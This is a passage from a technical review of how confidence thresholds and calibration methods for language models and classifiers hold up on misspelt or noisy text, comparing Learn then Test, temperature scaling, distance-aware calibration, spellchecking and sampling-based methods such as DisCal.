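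Here $\tau$ is the threshold, $\theta(\tau)$ is the accuracy of the clean answers it accepts, and $\alpha$ is the target. The slack in this example is one point, or nine answers out of 900.

### Models that return a probability for each option

Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, tested how well such thresholds hold on noisy text. They used typed decision models, like those in Delaunay's comparison of sizes. The caller supplies a text, a question and a list of options. The model gives each option $j$ a score $z_j$ and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

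$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_l e^{z_l}}$$

A typed decision model chooses an answer in one pass. It picks the option with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. *Typed Decision Models* (2026), an audit of early studies, found that users of these models commonly send low-confidence cases to a second stage.

Brom and Weigang compared two such models. Jev, the commercial model mentioned earlier, is available only over the internet. Laya is an open model that anyone can run and train further. Its multilingual version has 322 million parameters and takes about 12 milliseconds per message on an ordinary processor.

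The messages were 2,000 short requests to a digital assistant, such as "eliminar uma lista" (delete a list), from a collection called MASSIVE. All of them appeared in both Portuguese and English. For each message, the model had to choose what the user wanted from five options. Brom and Weigang used half of the messages to set thresholds and the other half to test them.

### Choosing a threshold from a sample

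The simplest method is to take the lowest threshold at which 95% of the accepted answers in a labelled sample are right. But this favours thresholds that do well on the sample by luck. If accuracy on the sample only just reaches 95%, the true accuracy is about as likely to be below 95% as above it.

Brom and Weigang measured this risk with a violation rate. They drew thousands of random samples, set a threshold on each, and counted how often the accepted answers in the test set fell short of the target. A violation rate of 40% means four samples in ten led to a threshold that was too low. The rate doesn't measure how far short the answers fell. A sample for which the method accepts nothing counts as a success, so readers need to consider the rate together with the number of accepted answers.

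A safer method, called Learn then Test, requires evidence that the accuracy is above the target. If $c$ of the $n$ accepted answers in the sample are right, a threshold passes when

$$\Pr\bigl(\text{Bin}(n,\,0.95) \ge c\bigr) \le 0.05$$

The left side is the chance of getting at least $c$ right answers if the true accuracy were only 95%. The method starts with a strict threshold and lowers it until the test fails. With 500 accepted answers, at most 16 may be wrong, compared with 25 under the simple method. The sample needs at least 59 accepted answers, even if all of them are right.

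Brom and Weigang ran 190 evaluations in which the sample and the test messages came from the same source, with targets that included 95% and 99%. The simple method's violation rate was clearly above 5% in 147 of them, while Learn then Test stayed within 5% in all 190. Learn then Test also accepted fewer answers, averaging 478 out of 1,000 for Jev, compared with 659 for the simple method.

Both methods depend almost entirely on the order of the confidences, so rescaling the confidences would barely change which answers they accept. A company can instead set the threshold from costs, but this requires calibrated confidences. If a review costs $C_r$ and a wrong action costs $C_e$, the best threshold is $1 - C_r/C_e$, or 0.9 when an error costs as much as ten reviews.

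### What typing noise did to the target

Brom and Weigang set thresholds on clean messages and applied them to noisy ones. They added typos to 5%, 10% or 20% of the words by replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key, or by deleting, doubling or swapping letters. In a mixed version, they also swapped neighbouring words and removed capitals, punctuation and accents. They tested Laya as released and after fine-tuning on 11,274 clean, labelled messages in Portuguese.

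The violation rates in the table are for a 95% target. They come from a method that is similar to Learn then Test but accepts somewhat more answers and has no formal guarantee.

| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, 10% typos | Accuracy, 10% mixed noise | Violation rate, clean | Violation rate, 10% mixed noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, Portuguese | 95.0% | 93.9% | 93.9% | 0% | 15% |
| Jev, English | 96.1% | 94.7% | 94.8% | 0% | 75% |
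| Fine-tuned Laya, Portuguese | 97.3% | 94.4% | 93.9% | 0% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned Laya, English | 97.3% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 0% | 97% |
| Released Laya, Portuguese | 73.2% | 68.6% | 64.6% | 18% | 98% |
| Released Laya, English | 81.6% | 75.2% | 74.4% | 1% | 18% |

Typos and mixed noise lowered Jev's accuracy by 0.7 to 2.2 points on average, yet it missed its target in 9 of the 12 conditions with such noise, with violation rates of 13% to 81%. The fine-tuned Laya lost 2.4 to 5.7 points and missed its target in 11 of the 12. Learn then Test failed in the same way.

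The slack, meaning how far accuracy on accepted clean messages exceeds the target, explains most of this. The fine-tuned Laya was right on 97.3% of all clean messages, so the threshold could accept nearly every answer and still meet the target with about 2.3 points of slack. The smallest loss from noise was slightly larger than that. In English, Jev accepted more than 99% of the clean messages and had 1.2 points of slack, but the 10% mixed noise lowered its accuracy by 1.3 points.

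A larger loss of accuracy doesn't always do more harm. In English, the released Laya lost 7.2 points to the mixed noise, but its violation rate was only 18%. It was already so inaccurate on clean text that its threshold accepted fewer than 600 messages in 1,000, so most of the new errors were probably in answers that a person would check anyway. In Portuguese, it missed its target almost every time. It had already missed the target in 18% of samples on clean text, although Brom and Weigang write that every system met the target on clean text.

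Even with a violation rate near 100%, the fine-tuned Laya's accepted answers were still about 94% accurate. For a company, the increase in errors matters more. On 1,000 Portuguese messages, the model made 27 errors with clean text and 61 with mixed noise, and the software would have acted on nearly all of them.

Confidence did little to prevent this. In a repeat of the Portuguese test, three fine-tuned versions of Laya accepted between 994 and 997 of 1,000 clean messages, and between 983 and 996 with typos. The clean and noisy counts seem to come from slightly different sets of messages, so these small differences mean little. On a harder task, sorting financial tweets by sentiment, the number of accepted answers fell from around 840 to around 730. Confidence fell there, but not enough, and the violation rates were still between 21% and 87%.

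Even decisions that the fine-tuned Laya made with a probability of 0.9999 could change after a single typo chosen to mislead it.

### Why statistical guarantees don't help

Learn then Test guarantees at least a 95% chance of choosing a threshold that meets the target, but only for new messages from the same source as the sample. Statisticians call such messages exchangeable with the sample, because shuffling the two together would make no difference. Clean and misspelt messages are not exchangeable. A larger clean sample gives a more precise estimate of accuracy on clean text, but it contains no information about how much typos will reduce accuracy.

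*False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) shows the same failure in a simulation with six groups of data. Certified thresholds missed their target in at most 1% of trials when the sample and the test both included all six groups, but in 9% to 30% of trials when the sample came from three groups and the test from the other three.

Even a small change can raise the violation rate. Brom and Weigang also tested the fine-tuned Laya on new, clean Portuguese messages from another part of MASSIVE, where its accuracy was 96.5% instead of 97.5%. With a 99% target, Learn then Test's violation rate rose to 30%. On news headlines, typos lowered Jev's accuracy by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance, but the violation rate was 20% with a 95% target and 50% with a 90% target.

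Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a threshold will hold, either. Brom and Weigang set Jev's threshold on English messages and applied it to the same requests in 51 other languages and regional versions. Jev's expected calibration error (ECE) stayed between 0.009 and 0.030, but the model met the 95% target in only eight of the 51. It met the target wherever accuracy was at most 1.1 points lower than in English and missed it wherever accuracy was at least 1.2 points lower, as the slack of 1.2 points would suggest.

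### Setting the threshold on realistic text

The labelled sample should therefore look like the messages the software will receive, typos included. The best source is a random selection of recent messages, because simulated noise can leave out important kinds of error. Brom and Weigang's simulated noise, for example, had no abbreviations or speech-recognition errors.

In their test on Portuguese fake news, typos lowered the fine-tuned Laya's score by only half a point, and it still met its target. Removing the punctuation lowered the score by 34 points, because the model had learned to rely on quotation marks and exclamation marks, which were more common in the fake articles in its training data. A company that expected only typos, and tested only those, would have wrongly concluded that the model was safe for messy text.

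Accuracy can meet the target overall but fall short on misspelt messages, just as it can for a small group of writers, so it makes sense to check clean and misspelt messages separately.

Companies that start without labelled noisy messages can leave a margin for noise by choosing a stricter threshold than the clean sample requires. Jev got 53 of 1,000 clean Portuguese messages wrong. Sending the least certain 10% to a person removes 32 of these errors, about one for every three reviews, so 97.7% of the 900 automatic answers are right. If noise then added 22 errors, the largest average loss for Jev, and all of them were among the automatic answers, 95.2% would still be right. The same margin would not have been enough for the fine-tuned Laya, which lost up to 5.7 points. Going from 90% to 80% automatic answers takes about six reviews for each error removed on clean text, and below 80% there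 are almost no errors left to remove.

Training on noisy text also helps somewhat. When Brom and Weigang added noise to half of Laya's training messages, its accuracy on Portuguese messages with 10% mixed noise rose from 93.0% to 94.6%, with no loss of accuracy on clean ones.

### Rechecking the threshold as messages change

A threshold that suits this month's messages may be too low next month, for example if more people start writing from their phones. Brom and Weigang simulated this with streams of 9,000 Portuguese messages in which the share of noisy ones rose from none to all and fell back every 2,000 messages. They compared several ways of adapting and counted how many blocks of 500 messages had less than 95% accuracy among the accepted answers.

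| Method | Blocks below 95% | Cost per message |
|---|---|---|
| Set the threshold again for every block, with Learn then Test | 1% | 0.49 |
| Retrain the model every 3,000 messages | 44% | 0.58 |
| Keep updating the estimated accuracy at each confidence level | 51% | 0.61 |

The penalty counts each review as 1 and each wrong action as 10. Of the methods in the table, setting the threshold again for every block had the lowest penalty and was the most reliable. But it needed a person to label 334 of every 1,000 messages, about 300 because their answers fell below the threshold and the rest as random checks of accepted answers. The software therefore handled only about 70% of the messages on its own.

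The random checks are necessary because people otherwise see only the low-confidence answers, which don't show how many errors get through above the threshold. Checking 5% of the accepted answers gives only about 25 labels per block. If accuracy falls from 96% to 94%, the expected number of errors among those 25 rises from 1 to 1.5, a change too small to notice. To detect a two-point loss quickly, a company has to check many more accepted answers or combine the results of many blocks.

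Even resetting the threshold for every block left 37% of the later blocks below the target when the simulated change introduced topics the model had not seen in training.

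## Correcting confidence on noisy text

A stricter confidence threshold keeps out some of the errors that typos cause, but it also sends more answers to a person. Another option is to correct the confidence scores. A correction can change their level, so that average confidence matches accuracy, or their order, so that right answers score higher than wrong ones. The methods that need the least computation mainly correct the level. Correcting the order usually takes more information about each answer, which can mean running the model several times.

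### One temperature for all text

Temperature scaling divides the model's raw score $z_j$ for each option by a number $T$ before converting the scores into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_l e^{z_l/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 spreads the probability more evenly, so confidence falls but the chosen answer stays the same. With two options, for example, a temperature of 2 lowers a confidence of 95% to 81%. The tester picks the temperature that maximizes the probability of the right answers in a labelled sample. After that, the correction takes almost no time.

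Temperature scaling works well on text that resembles the sample used to fit it. *Safety-Flag* (2026) fitted a temperature for each of four content-moderation models on a random half of the data and tested it on the other half. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell by a factor of 3.5 to 6.

In their 2023 study, Zhang and colleagues fitted a temperature on clean text and applied it to misspelt Twitter messages, where it barely helped.

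| Letter noise | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.020 | 0.019 |
| 10% | 0.099 | 0.096 |
| 30% | 0.291 | 0.284 |
| 50% | 0.301 | 0.292 |

BERT was already well calibrated on the clean messages, so the best temperature for them was only 1.03. With two options, that temperature would lower a confidence of 95% to 94.6%. The clean sample didn't show how overconfident BERT would become on messages with typos.

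The same method did better on the study's other two tasks, where the clean temperatures were 1.52 and 1.71. Averaged over all kinds and levels of noise, BERT's ECE fell from 0.133 to 0.079 on deciding whether a sentence answers a question, and from 0.083 to 0.049 on sorting news. On noisy text, a clean temperature still corrects the overconfidence that a model already has on clean text, but not the extra overconfidence that noise adds.

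Yu and colleagues came to a more favourable conclusion in their French tests because the errors they tested lowered the models' accuracy by less than two points, which left little extra overconfidence to correct. A temperature fitted on clean text lowered the ECE of all six models at both levels of errors. Gemma-3-27B, for example, had an ECE of 0.164 on clean text and 0.166 at the heavier level, and the temperature cut the latter to 0.031.

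As the LLaDA results showed, temperature scaling does little to improve how answers are ranked by confidence, and *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) found the same on yes-or-no questions. With three or more options, the answers to two questions can change places in the ranking. For example, probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20% on one question have a higher maximum than 59%, 40% and 1% on another, but at a temperature of 2 the maxima become 46% and 51%. The method does not ensure that such changes move correct answers above wrong ones.

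A very high temperature can also make a poor confidence score look good. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) found that fitted temperatures were mostly between 5 and 10. These lowered the confidence on every question towards the model's overall accuracy, which reduces ECE without showing which answers are wrong. If a model puts nearly all its probability on one token, even the overall level of confidence may be hard to correct. According to *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), the differences between the raw scores are mostly noise in that case, and changing the temperature cannot restore the missing information.

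### Adjusting for how damaged the text is

Zhang and colleagues raise the temperature in proportion to how much the noise has changed the model's output:

$$T_{\text{noisy}} = (1+d)\,T_{\text{clean}}, \qquad d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\text{ent}(\tilde{x}_i)-\text{ent}(x_i)}{\text{ent}(x_i)}$$

Here $x_i$ is a clean text, $\tilde{x}_i$ is its noisy version, and ent is the entropy of the model's predicted labels. If the entropy doubles on average, the temperature doubles too. This method doesn't require labels for the noisy texts. On the Twitter messages, BERT's average temperature rose to 2.69, which would lower a 95% confidence to 75% when there are two options.

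The next table gives the mean ECE over three tasks, two models, and all kinds and levels of noise.

| Correction | Mean ECE |
|---|---|
| None | 0.149 |
| Averaging five runs with random parts of the model switched off | 0.131 |
| Temperature fitted on clean text | 0.117 |
| Weighted mix of three temperatures, fitted on clean text | 0.096 |
| Temperature raised by the distance between clean and noisy outputs | 0.076 |
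| Temperature raised by the change in entropy | 0.046 |

Most of the gain came at the higher noise levels. At the lowest level, the entropy method did about as well on the Twitter messages as the mix of three temperatures, so it may not help much with everyday typing.

The method also needs clean and noisy versions of the same texts, and a company doesn't have clean versions of its customers' misspelt messages. It could compare the model's entropy on this week's messages with its entropy on an older, clean sample, but a change of topic would affect the temperature too. The method applies one temperature to the whole batch, so the model would become underconfident on any clean messages in it.

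The factor $1+d$ is a rule of thumb that worked for two classifiers whose entropy rose with the noise. If typos hardly change a reasoning model's token probabilities, $d$ may be close to zero, in which case the correction will have almost no effect. When labelled noisy text is available, fitting the temperature directly on that text is simpler, as Yadav and colleagues did with LLaDA.

Gasparin and Detommaso (2024), in *Distance-aware Calibration for Pre-trained Language Models*, adjust each text separately and don't need a clean version of it. Their method measures how far a text is from the examples used to train the classifier:

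$$p'(y) = e^{-\phi d(x)}\,p(y) + \bigl(1-e^{-\phi d(x)}\bigr)\frac{1}{K}$$

In this formula, $d(x)$ is the distance between the model's internal representation of the text and those of the nearest training examples, $K$ is the number of labels, and $\phi$ sets how quickly confidence falls with distance. Confidence stays nearly unchanged for text close to the training examples, while the predicted probabilities for distant text move towards an equal split between the labels.

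In one of their examples, a classifier correctly labelled "simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Given "sKmple in fo#m but r8ch with h7man events", it switched to negative and remained almost 100% confident. The correction lowered its confidence to 58%. With two labels, the original prediction therefore had a weight of only 0.16, and an even split between the labels had the other 0.84 (0.16 × 1 + 0.84 × 0.5 = 0.58).

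On text with typos, the method calibrated BERT and RoBERTa better than temperature scaling did, especially when there were many errors. It can also change how answers rank by confidence, because two texts with the same original confidence may be at different distances. But the model can still be right about a strange-looking text. That was the weakness of Yadav and colleagues' typo detector, which was close to chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

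The method requires the classifier's training examples, a sample of unrelated text for choosing $\phi$, and a fixed number of labels $K$. People who use a commercial language model rarely have its training data, and free-text answers have no fixed number of labels. The method is therefore mostly useful to companies that train their own classifiers.

### Correcting the spelling first

Correcting the text instead of the confidence addresses the cause of the problem. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) found no methods designed specifically to reduce the effect of misspellings on large language models, but ordinary spellcheckers take little compute and are easy to add.

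Yu and colleagues ran LanguageTool, a spelling and grammar checker, on their French questions before giving them to the models. With the heavier errors, accuracy rose by 0.2 to 0.9 points, recovering 18% to 60% of what each model had lost. ECE barely changed, and for three of the six models it rose slightly. The table shows two of the models.

| Correction | Qwen3-8B: accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Gemma-3-27B: accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
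|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2% | 0.056 | 0.388 | 78.0% | 0.166 | 0.379 |
| Clean temperature | 72.2% | 0.024 | 0.384 | 78.0% | 0.031 | 0.323 |
| Spelling | 73.1% | 0.050 | 0.378 | 78.3% | 0.164 | 0.371 |
| Both | 73.1% | 0.019 | 0.374 | 78.3% | 0.034 | 0.316 |

Their Brier score sums the squared errors over all the options, so the values are higher than under the definition given earlier. Using both corrections gave the lowest Brier score for every model at both levels of typos. The corrections work well together because the spellchecker undoes some of the damage from the typos, while the temperature reduces the overconfidence the models already had.

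These results may be better than a company would get in practice, because Yu and colleagues accepted only suggestions that matched the three kinds of error they had introduced, and real messages contain other kinds. In the harder cases described earlier, spellcheckers and rewriting by a language model recovered little of the lost accuracy and sometimes lowered accuracy further.

A wrong correction can also hide the damage. Suppose a user asks for the capital of "Nigera". If the model reads the name as Nigeria in about 60% of runs and as Niger in the rest, its answers would vary between "Abuja" and "Niamey", and this disagreement would be a warning.

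If a spellchecker changes the name to "Niger" first, the model receives an ordinary question and answers "Niamey" every time, probably with high confidence. A confidence correction that uses only the repaired text cannot detect the mistake.

One way to account for uncertainty about a correction is to have the model answer each likely version of the question and weight each answer by the probability of that version, as is done with alternative speech transcripts. If a spellchecker gives a misspelled country name a 70% chance of being Nigeria and a 30% chance of being Niger, and the model is 95% confident in the capital it names for each, the combined confidence in Abuja is 0.7 × 0.95, or about 67%. A simpler check is to have the model answer both the original and the corrected question, and send the case to a person if the answers differ. Researchers don't seem to have tested how either method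 affects calibration on text with typos.

### Asking the same question several times

Sampling agreement requires one run of the model per sample, but it can improve how answers are ranked by confidence as well as the overall level of confidence. Different runs of a reasoning model may read a damaged question differently. Misreadings often lead to different wrong answers, while runs that recover the intended question tend to agree. If 60% of runs recover it and the rest are split evenly between four misreadings, each leading to a different wrong answer, the right answer gets 60% of the votes and each wrong one gets 10%.

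Answers can also vary for reasons unrelated to spelling. In an example from *DisCal*, "Jsh" buys a house for $80,000, spends $50,000 on repairs and raises its value by 150%. Five runs gave four different answers for his profit, from a loss of $10,000 to a gain of $195,000. The only typo is in the man's name, and the runs differed in what they applied the 150% to. Low agreement is still a good reason to check the answer, but it doesn't show that a typo caused the problem.

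Agreement between runs doesn't reliably indicate confidence when every run makes the same mistake. If a model is asked for the capital of "Austraia" and always reads the word as Austria instead of Australia, all the runs will answer "Vienna", and the agreement will be 100%.

More runs give a more precise estimate, but the benefit shrinks quickly. If a share $p$ of all possible runs would give a certain answer, the standard error of the estimate from $M$ runs is

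$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{M}}$$

For $p = 0.7$, the standard error is 20 percentage points with five runs, 14 with ten, 10 with twenty and 5 with a hundred. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), which tested questions about medical images, found that 10 to 20 runs were enough for stable results and that 100 added little. *DisCal* found that most of the improvement on misspelt maths problems came from increasing the number of runs from one to five.

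Rewording a question can help more than asking it more times in the same words. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, asked GPT-3.5 quiz questions from TriviaQA and measured how much its answers varied in meaning.

| Runs per question | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 6 runs of one wording | 0.790 |
| 12 runs of one wording | 0.835 |
| 6 wordings, one run each | 0.849 |
| 4 wordings, three runs each | 0.874 |

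Using six different wordings of a question worked slightly better than running one wording twelve times. Cox and colleagues argue that a model's answers depend partly on the exact words of the question, so those words influence every run of the same wording in the same way. The benefit was much smaller for a Llama 2 model without chat training, whose AUROC rose only from 0.875 to 0.881 when twelve runs were spread across several wordings.

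These questions had no deliberate typos. To reword a misspelt question, a program first has to interpret it, and if it misreads the question, every new wording may contain the same mistake. Researchers testing misspelt text should therefore have the program reword the original question independently each time.

### DisCal: combining agreement with token probability

The method in *DisCal* uses five runs to correct the token-probability confidence $C$ of the first answer. It calculates the share $S$ of runs that gave the most common answer, and the entropy $H$ of all five answers, which is higher when they are more scattered. The corrected confidence is

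$$\hat{C} = C \times \sigma(-3.11H + 1.21S + 0.90)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The three fitted numbers come from misspelt GSM8K training problems answered by the 7B DeepSeek model. The fitting process penalises the squared error of each confidence, wrong answers that score above right ones, and gaps between confidence and accuracy within bins.

Five answers can split in only seven ways, so when $C$ is close to 1, as it often is for reasoning models, the corrected confidence is close to one of seven values.

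| How the five answers split | Largest share | Entropy | Corrected confidence if $C=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 0 | 89% |
| 4, 1 | 80% | 0.50 | 58% |
| 3, 2 | 60% | 0.67 | 39% |
| 3, 1, 1 | 60% | 0.95 | 21% |
| 2, 2, 1 | 40% | 1.05 | 13% |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 40% | 1.33 | 6% |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 20% | 1.61 | 2% |

In the dice problem described earlier, the five answers split 3–2, so $H = 0.673$ and $S = 0.6$, and the first answer had $C = 0.9995$. The sum inside $\sigma$ is −0.467, so $\sigma$ equals 0.385, and the corrected confidence is also 0.385. But the first answer was marked correct, and 60% of the runs agreed with it, so the correction may have lowered the confidence too much.

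One right answer can't prove that, but the formula gives a reason to suspect it. DisCal scores the first answer without checking whether it is the most common one. With a 3–2 split, the first answer belongs to the majority 60% of the time. Suppose majority answers are right 50% of the time and minority answers 20%. Average accuracy is then 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 20%, or 38%, so a confidence of 39% is about right overall, but it is 11 points too low for majority answers and 19 points too high for minority answers. Using the share of runs that agree with the first answer would separate the two cases.

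The next table compares DisCal with simple agreement when 30% of the words contain errors.

| Model and problems | ECE, agreement | ECE, DisCal | AUROC, agreement | AUROC, DisCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B, SVAMP | 0.088 | 0.052 | 0.758 | 0.825 |
| DeepSeek 7B, GSM8K | 0.141 | 0.049 | 0.812 | 0.849 |
| DeepSeek 7B, AIME | 0.282 | 0.080 | 0.744 | 0.890 |
| GLM-Z1 9B, SVAMP | 0.108 | 0.074 | 0.700 | 0.680 |
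| GLM-Z1 9B, GSM8K | 0.133 | 0.071 | 0.717 | 0.712 |
| GLM-Z1 9B, AIME | 0.314 | 0.068 | 0.705 | 0.899 |

DisCal had a lower ECE in every row. The same three fitted numbers also worked well on other models and on much harder problems. On AIME, they lowered the ECE of the 32B Qwen2.5 model from 0.771 to 0.063. The ranking results were more mixed, as simple agreement had a slightly higher AUROC for GLM-Z1 on the two easier sets.

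The two scores are not fully comparable, because the agreement score applies to the most common answer and DisCal's score applies to the first. Someone who has done five runs would normally use the most common answer, but DisCal gives no confidence score for it.

Replacing the fitted weights with simple weights of −1, 1 and 0 barely changed the AUROC for the 7B DeepSeek model on GSM8K (0.843 instead of 0.849), but raised the ECE from 0.049 to 0.125. The better ranking of correct answers above wrong ones therefore comes from the five answers, and fitting the weights mainly brings confidence closer to accuracy.

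Removing one signal at a time had these effects for Skywork-7B on GSM8K.

| Version | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Full DisCal | 0.059 | 0.824 |
| Without entropy | 0.195 | 0.758 |
| Without largest share | 0.186 | 0.824 |
| Without token probability | 0.117 | 0.816 |

Entropy matters most for the order. The importance of the largest share is less clear. If removing it left the other weights unchanged, the factor for five matching answers would fall from 0.89 to 0.71, which could explain much of the rise in ECE. DisCal still works fairly well without token probabilities, so people could use a version of it with commercial models that don't provide them.

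The benefit also depends on the kind of typo. These are the GSM8K results for each kind.

| Error | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped letters | 0.149 | 0.126 | 0.594 | 0.873 |
| Deleted letters | 0.181 | 0.118 | 0.595 | 0.887 |
| Inserted characters | 0.490 | 0.134 | 0.694 | 0.799 |
| Replaced characters | 0.557 | 0.096 | 0.661 | 0.909 |

For swapped letters, which are common in ordinary typing, DisCal greatly improved the order but hardly changed the ECE. It may have turned overconfidence into underconfidence, because its weights were fitted on a mixture that includes errors much more harmful than swapped letters. The ECE wouldn't reveal this, since it doesn't measure the direction of the remaining error. Fitting the weights on typos like those users make would probably help.

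The published ECEs are all for text with 30% of the words changed. For 10% and 20%, *DisCal* reports how far the method lowered confidence, but not whether that was the right amount. It gives no results for clean text, which a company would need if most of its messages had few errors. All the noise was simulated except in one example, and all the tests used maths problems with a short final answer that software can compare. The method also requires generating five times as much text as a single answer.

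### Repeated runs inside a classifier

Running a model repeatedly doesn't always help with typos. *UAT-LITE* (Hossain, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) runs a BERT classifier ten times with random units switched off. It weakens the attention scores of tokens whose representations vary most between runs, then averages the outputs.

In a test on 500 film-review sentences, the method lowered ECE on clean text from 0.062 to 0.055. With 5% letter swaps, it lowered ECE only from 0.133 to 0.132, and accuracy fell by about ten points with or without it. The gain on clean text is uncertain because in the main experiment, which averaged five repeats, the method raised ECE on this task from 0.053 to 0.061, although it lowered the average over three tasks from 0.107 to 0.096.

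Ordinary temperature scaling lowered that average to 0.037 and took almost no extra time, while UAT-LITE took 22.7 times as long as the plain classifier. Hossain and colleagues present UAT-LITE as an addition to temperature scaling rather than a replacement, but their results give little reason to use it for typos.

### Choosing a remedy

The best correction depends on the available data and on whether the level or the order of the confidence scores needs repair. The hidden-state readout described earlier can also improve the order without repeated runs of the model, but it requires access to the model's internals and marked answers from the same task.

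| Situation | Remedy to try first | What it repairs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence on clean text, few typos | Temperature fitted on clean text | Level | Misses overconfidence added by typos |
| Labelled misspelt text available | Temperature fitted on that text | Level | Goes out of date when the errors change |
| Paired clean and noisy texts, no labels for the noisy ones | Temperature raised by the change in entropy | Level | Does little if entropy doesn't react |
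| A classifier with its training data available | Distance-aware calibration | Level, sometimes order | Treats unusual text as likely to be wrong |
| Obvious typos in ordinary words | Spellchecker plus temperature scaling | Accuracy and level | A wrong correction hides the damage |
| Reasoning problems with short answers | Sampling agreement, or DisCal after refitting | Level and order | Several runs can share one misreading |
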